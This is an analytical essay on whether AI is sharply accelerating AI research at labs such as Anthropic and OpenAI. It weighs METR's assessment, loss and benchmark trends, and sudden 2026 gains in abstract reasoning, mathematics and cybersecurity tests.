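METR later repeated the experiment with newer tools. In a February update, METR (2026) called the new data unreliable, mainly because more developers had refused to take part if it meant working without AI. Those who refuse are probably the people AI helps most, so the measured speedup would be too low. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, and it couldn't time tasks properly when developers ran several agents at once. It thought AI was probably speeding developers up more than a year earlier, but couldn't reliably estimate by how much.

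In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, respondents estimated that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026, and they expected a multiplier of 2.5 by March 2027. If AI added nothing before ChatGPT came out in late 2022, the multiplier rose by about 0.13 a year until March 2025 and by 0.7 in the following year. By the calculation used for Go, that is a jump of about four years, or three on a logarithmic scale, which is in the same range as AlexNet's.

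But respondents gave the March 2025 figure from memory, and METR's trial found a slowdown in almost the same period. The rise since then has been even steeper than reported if the true figure was 1.0, or gentler if people still overestimate the benefit, and the survey can't show which is the case.

### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

A lab's own records avoid some of these problems. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) draws on eleven weeks, starting 12 August 2026, in which Anthropic gave a small METR team access to its data and staff. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use.

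METR's main public measure was AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The interval understates the uncertainty, because other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure was 1.4. METR suggests this figure may be lower because the index underrated Anthropic's earlier models, or because other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

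Overall, METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, though it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

This is a large acceleration but so far a small jump. At 1.9 times the old rate, Anthropic makes 1.9 years of progress in a year, which puts it 0.9 years ahead of its earlier trend. The lead is 0.5 to 1.8 years using the confidence interval, and less than five months using the figure of 1.4. AlphaGo was four to five years ahead of the trend in Go. Anthropic would have to keep up the new rate for more than four years to match that lead.

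In the same assessment, METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the *current* acceleration, but called this substantially uncertain. It thought other factors had probably influenced the acceleration in late 2025, and was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the explanation. AI still couldn't make highly significant contributions by itself to the most important parts of training a model, although researchers described "signs of life". So if METR is right, AI has sped up Anthropic mostly by helping people. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop a further acceleration over the next year.

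Outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and METR says Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the details could help other developers move faster. Bot Mutiny lists estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks among the missing material. Readers would need both to judge the 80% figure. They have the AECI graph and METR's assurance that the rest of the evidence supports it.

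METR's judgment deserves some weight. It took no payment from Anthropic apart from free use of its models, and it published its complaints about the redactions despite the risk to its future access. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed that person's work. But METR's explanation of the causes is still a guess, and the team thought the evidence it had seen was open to several interpretations.

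Anthropic's motives are harder to judge. It was preparing to sell shares to the public when it invited METR in (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, Associated Press). A finding that its research was speeding up might appeal to investors, but it could also bring Anthropic under its own safety rules, and its chief executive was calling for the industry to slow down.

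### Anthropic's line at two

Those rules include a threshold for "dramatic acceleration". Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, summarises the version that took effect in July 2026. Anthropic meets the threshold when two things are true:

1. It observes or expects overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research.
2. The increase is plausibly due to AI automating research, and not to faster growth in compute or other inputs.

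In a public document in August, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research a good deal, though "not yet by a factor of 2". A private version was less definite, with a central estimate just under two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but still considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version. METR judged in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the models of mid-July had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

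By early November Anthropic was telling prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but not on the assessment, thinks Anthropic had already crossed it. The difference between 1.97 and 2 has consequences under Anthropic's rules, but Anthropic could cross the threshold through steady progress as easily as through a jump.

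### A step or a steeper line?

A jump should show up on the AECI graph around Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026 but did not make generally available. It scored about 161, up from about 153 for Claude Opus 4.6 two months earlier. At the old trend of 15.7 points a year, that eight-point gain would have taken about six months, so the jump put progress about four months ahead of the trend. People who use these models noticed a big difference, but on this index the jump was less than a tenth the size of AlphaGo's.

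Anthropic's own trend lines show that a few data points can establish little. If the trend bends at Opus 4.5, growth rises from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, a factor of 1.9. If it bends one model later, at Opus 4.6, growth rises from 15.7 to 67.4 points a year, a factor of 4.3. The next model after Mythos Preview, Opus 4.7, was released nine days later and was back on the old trend line.

METR's graph includes unreleased models, which continue upwards at the faster rate. Adding them raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to about 1.9. A single step at Mythos Preview, with no change in the underlying rate, can't explain this continued rise. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, grants that a single step was a reasonable reading when only the models Anthropic had announced were public.

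A jump combined with a steeper trend would also fit the data. In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), dprkay, a commenter on the forum LessWrong, used an AI model to redraw METR's graph with different trend lines. One version has a jump at Mythos Preview, followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate. Another changes the slope ten weeks after an early version of Mythos Preview, to allow time for researchers to learn to use it and for its help to reach new models. In that version, growth is 1.69 times the earlier rate. Some of the unreleased models share dates with announced ones. If they are versions of the same underlying models, as dprkay suspects, they add less independent evidence than the number of dots on the graph suggests.

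The step, if there was one, may have come from human research or from a larger training run. Anthropic attributed the gains it could identify to human research, and the people responsible told it in interviews that the AI models available at the time had not helped significantly. But Mythos Preview is also reportedly part of a new tier of models bigger than Opus. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, guessed in the spring that training it took about $10^{27}$ arithmetic operations, which is roughly in line with the industry's long-run trend in training compute for a leading model in 2026.

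So Mythos Preview may have been an ordinary size for its date. It could look like a jump if the Opus models around it were unusually small, as dprkay suggests. This is compatible with METR's statement that growth in training compute didn't speed up, because individual models can fall above or below a steady trend.

On any of these readings, the most visible step in Anthropic's record probably had little to do with AI doing research. AI's contribution seems to have grown afterwards, when staff could use Mythos Preview. That looks like a feedback loop getting stronger, and dprkay's best guess follows the same pattern, with an acceleration of about 1.5 times for much of 2026 that reached 2 times only recently.

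Some of that acceleration may have causes other than AI. Of the eleven Anthropic researchers METR quotes, one called hiring the biggest factor and another put it among the top two. A third favoured a non-AI explanation that Anthropic redacted.

### One acceleration per lab

The blogger nostalgebraist offers a different account of the same data in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a comment thread that began in 2024. In mid-to-late 2024, the industry's best ECI scores began to rise about twice as fast. Nearly all of this speedup came from OpenAI's models, when the company started using reinforcement learning to train models to reason at length before answering. The scores of Anthropic's models didn't start rising faster until late 2025, when their rate of improvement also roughly doubled. That change is visible without AECI or any unreleased models.

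Each company has sped up once, at a different time. If AI research assistance had produced a second acceleration on top of the first, the industry should now be moving about four times as fast as before 2024. Perhaps Anthropic got the benefit of large-scale reasoning training a year later than OpenAI. Epoch AI also attributed the acceleration it found to reasoning models.

This would be a familiar catch-up effect, in which a company adopts an existing method late and then improves faster. It would also help explain why METR's estimate drops to 1.4 when other developers' models are included. METR's judgement that AI causes most of the acceleration *now*, whatever started it, counts against this explanation, but METR's reasons are redacted. The objection is strongest for late 2025, and METR largely agrees with it for that period.

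Averages across companies can also make growth appear to accelerate when each company is roughly keeping to its own trend. Todd gives an example from revenue in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* OpenAI's revenue has been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold. As Anthropic became a larger part of the total, the leading companies' combined growth rose from 3.2 times in 2024 to 4.7 times in 2025 and an annual rate of 8 times in early 2026.

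### From merged code to labour speedup

Benchmark scores measure the results of AI research. For the work researchers do, the best-known figure is the eightfold rise in merged code per person at Anthropic between 2021–2024 and the second quarter of 2026. Thomas Kwa infers from this, in only a few steps, a labour speedup of more than two times.

Suppose researchers used to spend a share $t$ of their time on code, code output has grown by a factor $c$, and AI gives no help with anything else. In the simplest economic model,

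$$\text{labour speedup} = c^{\,t}$$

With half their time spent on code, that is $8^{0.5}$, or about 2.8. If coding took a third of their time, it would be 2.

The model assumes that extra code can partly make up for a shortage of other work. Kwa's more interesting result is that the answer barely depends on how far this is true. Take three cases, all starting from half the time on code:

- **Extra code is useless without equally more of everything else.** Even if coding took no time at all, researchers could only double their other work, so they would only want twice as much code. An eightfold increase rules this out.
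- **Extra code is a poor substitute.** Researchers would shift their time to other work. To get eight times the code anyway, AI would have to make coding about 23 times faster, and the overall speedup would be 2.7.
- **Extra code is a perfect substitute.** Researchers would spend all their time coding. Twice the hours and eight times the code means four times as much per hour, so the speedup is 4.

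The weak point is the eightfold figure, which comes from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. That paper calls it almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain. In METR's 2025 trial, developers wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines for a task when they could use AI. If Anthropic's code is now 1.8 times as wordy as before, the eightfold figure drops to 4.4 and the speedup falls to 2.1. One of Kwa's colleagues thought it possible that the code was 1.5 times as wordy and that half of it had very little value, which would reduce the speedup to about 1.6. Kwa also assumes that researchers divide their time sensibly, though some may write more code because it has become fun.

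Kwa's own central guess is about 2.5 from coding agents alone. Help with reading, planning or analysis would come on top.

The same data are the most direct evidence on whether AI's contribution jumped, because they are quarterly. Code per person was 2.5 times the old level in the last quarter of 2025, 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026, when Anthropic's staff got Mythos Preview, and 8 times in the second. If output grew at a steady percentage rate during 2025, it grew almost as much in the first quarter of 2026 as it would have in four quarters at that rate, which put it about eight months ahead of that trend. Growth in the following quarter was much closer to the 2025 rate.

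By Kwa's formula, the labour speedup rose from 1.6 to 2.4 within about three months. This rise, which followed a better general-purpose model, is the clearest candidate for a jump in AI's contribution at any lab. But it covers only one quarter, and Anthropic itself distrusts the measure. It also fits poorly with a catch-up jump, because researchers had been using such models all along.

### From pace back to labour speedup

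Cotra works in the opposite direction. If overall progress has doubled, how much faster must researchers be working?

1. A model's capability depends on training compute and on the quality of the algorithms. Compute is growing as fast as before, so the algorithms have to account for the whole acceleration. If they used to contribute half of all progress, they must now improve three times as fast. If they contributed two thirds, the factor is 2.5. Cotra uses 2 to 3, to allow for doubt about the size and cause of the acceleration.
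2. Better algorithms come from labour and experiment compute. If the two matter equally, labour must grow by the square of that factor, which is 4 to 9.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. Hiring and growing compute used to offset this, but they haven't sped up, so AI's help has to keep growing just to hold the new pace. After several months, Cotra guesses, the speedup needed is about 10.

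A speedup of 10 means that each researcher does ten days' work in one day. Replacing each researcher with a team of ten would give a smaller speedup, because teams lose time to coordination and parts of the work can't run in parallel.

The steps multiply any error in the starting figure. The table starts from METR's different estimates of the acceleration and stops before Cotra's third step. It assumes that algorithms used to account for half of progress and that AI caused the whole change. The last column uses Ho and Whitfill's lower weight for labour.

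| Pace of progress | Improvement in algorithms | Labour speedup, equal weights | Labour speedup, labour's weight one third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 times | 1.2 times | 1.4 | 1.7 |
| 1.4 times | 1.8 times | 3.2 | 5.8 |
| 1.9 times | 2.8 times | 7.8 | 22 |
| 2.9 times | 4.8 times | 23 | 111 |

Using METR's figure of 1.4 gives a result close to Kwa's estimate, while using 1.9 gives at least three times that estimate. If AI caused only 80% of the acceleration, the 7.8 falls to about 6.

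Cotra says Anthropic's staff informally report a speedup of about 12 times, but the 2025 trial is a reason to be cautious about treating self-reports as confirmation. In April, an opt-in poll with 130 responses had given an average of about 4 times. Greenblatt argued in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* that a true fourfold speedup of everything employees do was very unlikely. Anthropic thought then that doubling the pace of progress would take a speedup of about 40 times, ten times what its staff had reported. If that was right and the pace has since doubled, either researchers are now 40 times faster, which nobody believes, or something other than AI caused much of the increase. If Cotra's weights are right, Anthropic was far too relaxed about this in April.

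Even taken at face value, the self-reports don't show a jump. The reported speedup tripled in about seven months, while AECI rose by perhaps 17 points, going by its new rate. The speedup therefore grew by about 7% per AECI point, slightly less than the 9% that Cunningham and colleagues estimated for the earlier period. It has risen in line with the models' capability, and both have risen quickly.

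### OpenAI's loss record

A much sharper break appeared at OpenAI. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026), Pachocki released the company's record of pretraining loss to encourage labs to agree on shared limits. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict text, and the loss is the logarithm of the model's perplexity. OpenAI had measured the loss of 13 models since GPT-3.5 on a fixed sample of its own code that the models had not been trained on.

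In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the record. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterward, 7.1 times as fast. If the loss is measured in natural logarithms, perplexity went from falling 2% a year to falling 14%. Other ways of fitting the trend give a speedup of between four and ten times.

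Nine months at 7.1 times the old rate equals more than five years of progress at the old rate, so by November OpenAI was about 4.6 years ahead of its earlier trend. With multipliers from four to ten, the lead ranges from about two to seven years. On this measure, a leading AI lab has had a jump as large as AlexNet's or AlphaGo's in the activity it cares about most.

The size of the jump depends heavily on the old rate, which was very low. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had nearly the same loss although they were almost three years apart. If the old rate had been 0.044 a year instead of 0.022, the jump would be under two years. Mowshowitz also relays a concern that the shape is partly an artefact, because the sample was small and OpenAI changed the way it splits text into units after GPT-4 and before GPT-4o.

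In *gw's Shortform*, the LessWrong commenter gw (2026) offers a simple explanation for the long flat stretch and the sudden drop. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. Its president, Greg Brockman, described Spud, a model from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this view, OpenAI fixed its problems, applied a backlog of ideas that people had come up with, and then used computing power it had been unable to exploit. This explanation doesn't require AI assistance to have contributed much. gw doesn't insist that this is what happened, only that other explanations have to be more convincing than this one.

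If gw is right, the break is a catch-up jump in pretraining by a company that had been slow to get a known approach to work, despite its money, motivation and close attention. The break would then be weak evidence of how useful AI is as a researcher.

The models' measured abilities did not jump along with the loss. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR finds no break at the same date in ECI or its own capability index. Loss and measured capability had diverged before. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, with much of the gain coming from reinforcement learning. Three METR researchers suggest that models also differ in how well they use a longer answer. Progress in that skill can raise benchmark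 scores without a change in loss, and when the loss later drops, the combined progress may look smooth.

Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's record on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. METR thinks Anthropic's loss has also fallen faster in 2026, but the change is less clear, perhaps because the loss had never stopped falling. Techkoll also reports METR's warning that the two companies used different data, so their curves aren't directly comparable. Still, gw's explanation would predict roughly this kind of curve, with no flat stretch and no clear break.

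### A public record of who did what

Company data rarely show whether an idea came from AI or a person, but every record in the nanoGPT speedrun has a named contributor. METR (2026) studied the speedrun's history in April. Over 22 months, 36 contributors had set 77 records and cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes. AI agents set four of the recent records. METR also graded how deep each idea was, from adjusting settings to new methods that others widely adopted.

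Four records out of 77 is about 5%, too few to suggest that AI had taken over. A month later, AI did better on one branch of the contest, where entrants try to reach the target in as few training steps as possible by changing little more than the optimizer, the rule for adjusting the network. In Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), two agents made about 10,000 training runs over two weeks. Both beat the best human result of 2,990 steps, and Claude Opus 4.7 reached the target in 2,930.

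That is a 2% improvement, and it took about 14,000 hours of GPU time. AI went from setting a few records to beating the human best, but crossing that threshold required only a very small gain.

Later results on this branch suggest how steady improvement might look like a leap. Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* covers 18 models. Claude Fable 5 came first with 2,726 steps, far ahead of Claude Opus 5 with 2,920. After the first 24 hours, however, they were close, at 3,010 and 3,045. Fable 5's run lasted 8.7 days and Opus 5's only 2.9, so most of the lead came from continuing to make progress for longer. A small improvement in the ability to keep going may therefore make a big difference to a lab that runs its agents for a week, but almost none to a lab that stops them after a day.

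### Who was surprised

METR's assessment of Anthropic surprised people who study this question professionally. Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, and Mowshowitz writes that METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration. On 10 November the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, published its *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. All the update's authors now thought that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless there was a substantial deliberate slowdown. Previously, even the one who expected it soonest had given it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

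A surprise on this scale is a reason to look for a jump, but forecasts can be wrong just as easily when growth is smooth. Expectations for Go had also drifted away from the trend before AlphaGo. If the labour speedup had been growing by a steady 10% a month, someone who assumed 3% would be off by a factor of more than two after a year, without any sudden change. Greenblatt may have made this kind of error, by underestimating how much AI was already helping or how much that help affects the pace of progress.

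Secrecy probably added to the shock. Mowshowitz wasn't surprised, and pointed out that six weeks earlier Anthropic had published an estimate of at least 1.5 times. Outsiders who revised their views in November were reacting to information that had built up gradually inside the company.

The revisions also shouldn't count as further evidence. The AI Futures Project changed its forecast mainly because of an estimate that AI was already speeding up research at one lab. If METR's figure turns out to be closer to 1.4 than to 1.9, the revision loses much of its support.

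## Sudden gains in fields the labs were already working on

AI's contribution to research inside the labs is hard to date because most of the evidence is private. Other fields have public tests with dated scores, and some of those scores changed very quickly in 2026. Abstract reasoning, mathematics and cybersecurity are useful cases because the labs were already working on all three. If competition ensures that somebody builds a slightly worse version of each advance first, none of these fields should have had a jump.

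A result can look sudden without any break in the underlying trend. A steadily improving model may go from failing a test to passing it, or a lab may use far more computing power on one problem than anyone has before. Neither requires models to improve any faster. A real change of method can make them improve faster, and that would be the strongest evidence against the argument from attention.

### Abstract reasoning

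ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small puzzle games that come without instructions. The player sees a coloured grid, has a few possible moves, and must work out the rules and the aim by trying them. According to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), ten members of the public attempted each game, and the foundation considered only games that at least two of them finished. At launch in March 2026, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%.

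The score rewards efficiency. If a typical successful person needs $h$ moves to finish a level and the model needs $a$, the model's score for that level is

$$\left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2$$

so taking twice as many moves as a person earns 25%. Later levels also count for more. In a game with five levels, a model that finishes only the first, in twice as many moves as a person, gets 1.7% for the whole game. If it did that in three games out of ten and failed at everything else, it would score 0.5% overall. Partial skill barely registers, and the score can climb steeply once a model gets past the early levels.

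The table's dates come from ARC Prize's *Results*. Its score for GPT-6.2 Astra on the standard setup is ARC Prize's figure, quoted by Mowshowitz in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026). The standard setup lets a model carry only its own notes from one move to the next, while the adapted setup also preserves its private reasoning.

| Model | Date in 2026 | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
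|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.5% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9 July | 7.8% | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | 24 July | 30.2% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2 September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 17 November | 70.3% | 100% |

Most of the rise came between July and September. Percentages understate progress near 0 and 100, so odds are a fairer measure. The odds implied by the best score grew about 17-fold from March to GPT-5.6 Sol, and about 20-fold in the eight weeks from Sol to GPT-6 Astra. By this measure, progress in those eight weeks was roughly twice as fast as before, a much smaller acceleration than the rise from 8% to 63% suggests.

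Some of the ability also existed before it showed up in the scores. OpenAI was puzzled that Sol did so badly at puzzle games after solving a longstanding problem in mathematics. OpenAI explains in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that the standard setup discarded the model's reasoning after every move and eventually dropped its oldest moves. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised the older moves, Sol's score went from 13.3% to 38.3% on the public games, which are easier than those used for the official scores. This looks like a small catch-up effect, since OpenAI already used both settings in its own products. But it can't explain the whole rise, because Astra was also far ahead of Sol on the standard setup.

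The number of moves models need, a finer measure, gives some support to the idea of a real jump. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes an almost binary pattern, in which models play about as efficiently as people once they understand how a game works. The test's designers had expected AI to solve games clumsily at first, with many more moves than a person. On the adapted setup, Astra used fewer moves than the typical person on 96% of levels. Within a single game, there was apparently little middle ground between not understanding it and playing it efficiently, but the share of games that models understand could still have grown smoothly.

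This kind of test drew considerable attention. ARC Prize's 2025 competition, which used an earlier set of puzzles called ARC-AGI-2, received 15,154 entries from 1,455 teams. OpenAI's o3 scored 3% on those puzzles in May 2025, which *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) treats as little better than noise. The best commercial model reached 37.6% that December and 92.5% the following July. Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose faster, but nobody can say how many years of progress arrived early, because the test was new and had no earlier trend for comparison. Its designers had also looked for games that are easy for people and hard for models. Scores on such a test start near zero, so almost any real improvement will look steep.

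The original ARC-AGI-1 puzzles are a better example of a large gain that came from a change of method rather than from scaling. From 2019 to 2024, labs put money and attention into making language models vastly bigger, but the models' scores on these puzzles stayed low. Then OpenAI's reasoning models o1 and o3 did much better. Models without this kind of reasoning still did poorly in March 2026.

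### Mathematics

In July 2025, the best-known evidence of AI's mathematical skill was a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad, where a strong student can solve a problem in an hour or two. Ten months later, an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart (The Decoder, *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning*, May 2026). By July 2026, Alpöge and Claude Fable had found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a longstanding question in algebra. In September, OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem by proving that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds. In October it proved the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to approximate the best solution to many problems, and in November Anthropic proved the Riemann hypothesis.

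Navier–Stokes and the Riemann hypothesis are both Millennium Prize problems, seven questions for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million each in 2000. People had solved one in 26 years. AI then helped to solve these two in under three months. At the old rate, two solutions would take about 52 years, so by the calculation used for Go, this is a jump of roughly 50 years. That number means little, because the old rate rests on a single solution and it is easy to pick a striking list after the results are in. Still, the results are hard to reconcile with the earlier pace under any interpretation.

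Spending accounts for some of it. About 10,000 agents worked on Navier–Stokes for 88 hours, according to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (September 2026). That is 880,000 hours of work, or a century for one agent running day and night. If one attempt succeeds with probability $p$ and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of $n$ succeeds is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

If $p$ is one in 10,000, a hundred attempts have about a 1% chance of success and 10,000 attempts have a 63% chance. So a lab could go from almost certain failure to probable success without improving its model. The agents presumably shared their findings, which would raise the chance further.

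People may also have contributed more than the headline suggests. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up its method after hearing of unpublished work by Buckmaster and Alpöge. OpenAI denies having seen that work.

Other results are harder to attribute to spending. Terence Tao wrote in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (July 2026) that the counterexample is extremely quick to check but very unlikely to be found by brute force. Models also don't always need an expert to choose the approach. METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) quotes Anthropic's account of a result on the Riemann hypothesis that preceded the November proof. A staff member who isn't a mathematician had asked Claude to "take a real stab" at the problem and left the mathematical choices to the model.

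The acceleration that Epoch AI traced to reasoning models had already appeared in its index of mathematics benchmarks before these results. With progress that fast, models could become able to solve many open problems within a few months. This is probably a large part of the explanation for the results, along with the willingness to run thousands of agents. Nobody has published what a 2025 model would have achieved with the same 880,000 hours, which would be the obvious way to separate the two causes.

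### Cybersecurity

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tests whether models can break into simulated company networks. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete AISI's 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended network, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model.

AISI then spent five months building a harder network, Zero Energy, with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol never solved the network, while both Astra models solved it in every completed run. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) gives the counts as 11 out of 11 for GPT-6 Astra and 12 out of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra. The median cost was $429 for GPT-6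 Astra and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, had expected the network to hold "for a lot longer".

AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, no human defenders were trying to stop the models, and a setup error gave them more initial access than AISI intended. The results don't show what the public versions would do, or how any version would fare against a company whose staff were watching for intruders.

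Finer measures changed much less between Sol and GPT-6 Astra, which were released eight weeks apart. The table combines figures from *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an evaluation by the security company Irregular, with two that the software developer Willison reports.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Zero Energy, completed runs | 0% | 100% |
| FrontierCyber, easy | 14% | 63% |
| FrontierCyber, medium | 15% | 30% |
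| FrontierCyber, hard | 17% | 39% |
| FrontierCyber, elite | 0% | 0% |
| CyScenarioBench | 27% | 59% |
| ExploitGym | 30.3% | 42.4% |
| ExploitBench | 78.5% | 100% |

The success rate roughly doubled on several of these tests in eight weeks, which is a large gain but much smaller than the change on Zero Energy. Sol did about equally well on easy and hard FrontierCyber tasks, so the labels may be a poor guide to difficulty. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports that Sol could also nearly complete AISI's easier network. A slightly worse version did come first, but counting only complete successes on Zero Energy couldn't reveal it.

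The small number of runs can also exaggerate the contrast. Eleven successes in eleven runs are compatible with a true success rate as low as 76%, and ten failures in ten runs with one as high as 26%. If Zero Energy takes 32 steps in a row, like the easier network, a model would succeed 26% of the time if it got each step right 96% of the time, and 76% of the time at about 99% per step. So if the true success rates were 26% and 76%, a modest gain in reliability per step would be enough to explain the difference.

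But this is probably only part of the explanation. Constantin reports that the models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and made their own tools, which AISI hadn't seen in its earlier networks.

The longer trend was already steepening. In November 2025 AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks that models could complete was doubling every eight months. By February it had revised that to 4.7 months, and in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* it found that the next two models were well above both trends. It couldn't tell whether they were a one-off break or the start of a faster trend. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* describes a separate study that found a doubling time of 9.8 months when measured from 2019, but 5.7 months when measured from 2024. The apparent speed depends partly on how much computing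 power testers allow. AISI's trend uses a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task (a token is a short piece of text), but its network tests allow up to 100 million, and the newest models gain most from the higher limit.

Labs and governments were paying attention to cybersecurity, mostly as a danger. OpenAI was checking Astra against its highest category of cyber risk before release. But AISI thinks cyber skills increasingly emerge as a by-product of general improvements in programming and autonomy, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. Watching a field closely doesn't prevent a jump in it if the jump comes from progress in general-purpose models and arrives with the next release.

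### A count of discoveries

Famous results may misrepresent how much has changed, so METR counted discoveries in public records up to mid-August 2026, whether or not anyone credited AI. It looked for changes in slope around January.

Reports of security flaws rose sharply. OpenSSL, which encrypts much of the internet's traffic, had 6 in all of 2025 and 39 by 5 August 2026, about eleven times the old rate. AI had demonstrably found 18 of the 39. In the first half of 2026, the total number of reported flaws rose by 45%, but the number that attackers were known to have exploited rose by only 10%. Exploitation may lag behind discovery, or many of the new flaws may matter less. People were also spending far more on looking for flaws. Anthropic alone had promised up to $100 million worth of Mythos Preview use for finding and fixing them.

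METR judged that mathematics had sped up "somewhat". Submissions in combinatorics nearly doubled between January and July, from 377 to 743 a month, but more papers don't necessarily mean more discoveries. Lists of open problems are a better guide, though METR called the evidence from them weak. Mathematicians resolved 13 of the 100 problems on Ben Green's list between 2019 and 2025, just under two a year. In the first part of 2026, AI resolved one problem and half of another, and three human authors resolved a different one.

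METR found no clear acceleration in optimisation, which means making a known process faster or more efficient. The seven records it studied include the nanoGPT speedrun, the Stockfish chess program and a contest to train an image classifier as quickly as possible on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures. AI set the latest acknowledged CIFAR-10 record by cutting the previous time of 2.59 seconds by about 23%, but people had made improvements of that size before. METR found the lack of a clear acceleration puzzling, because researchers had reported in January that a simple model could beat the best known results on all five optimisation problems they tried.

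METR's data end about three weeks before the release of GPT-6 Astra. On 6 October OpenAI released hundreds of AI-generated mathematical results, including the Unique Games proof that Scott Aaronson discusses in *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026). When METR made its count, only one Millennium problem had a solution. METR's cautious verdict on mathematics was reasonable in August but is now out of date. Its finding on optimisation may also be out of date, but none of these later results shows that.

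### How far the cases carry over

The gains in the three fields are not fully independent. GPT-6 Astra produced both the biggest rise on ARC-AGI-3 and the first success on Zero Energy, and OpenAI published its Navier–Stokes solution six days after releasing the model. A better general-purpose model can evidently improve results in several fields at once, possibly including AI research. OpenAI's unusually rapid progress in pretraining since February may partly explain these gains. If so, the three cases are closer to a single piece of evidence about what happens when a leading lab improves its models quickly.

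All three also give quick and fairly clear feedback. A game responds to every move, a computer can check a formal proof, and an attack on a test network either succeeds or doesn't. *ARC-AGI-3* argues that today's reasoning models can automate work wherever they have enough background knowledge and get exact feedback on whether they are right. AI research is well documented, so knowledge is unlikely to be the main obstacle. Exact feedback is much scarcer, because many ideas need expensive experiments and the results can be ambiguous.

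This matters most for the strategy of running thousands of agents. When 10,000 agents attempt a proof, a computer can check which attempts work. If they each proposed a training method instead, and each method needed the 3,000 GPU-hours that Epoch AI allowed in its test, trying them all would take 30 million GPU-hours, or about 3,400 GPUs running for a year. A large lab could do that for one important question but not for every question. Even if all 10,000 methods were useless, the best would look almost four standard deviations better than the baseline by chance alone. The lab would therefore have to repeat the most promising experiments, and then test whether the winner still worked on a much larger model.

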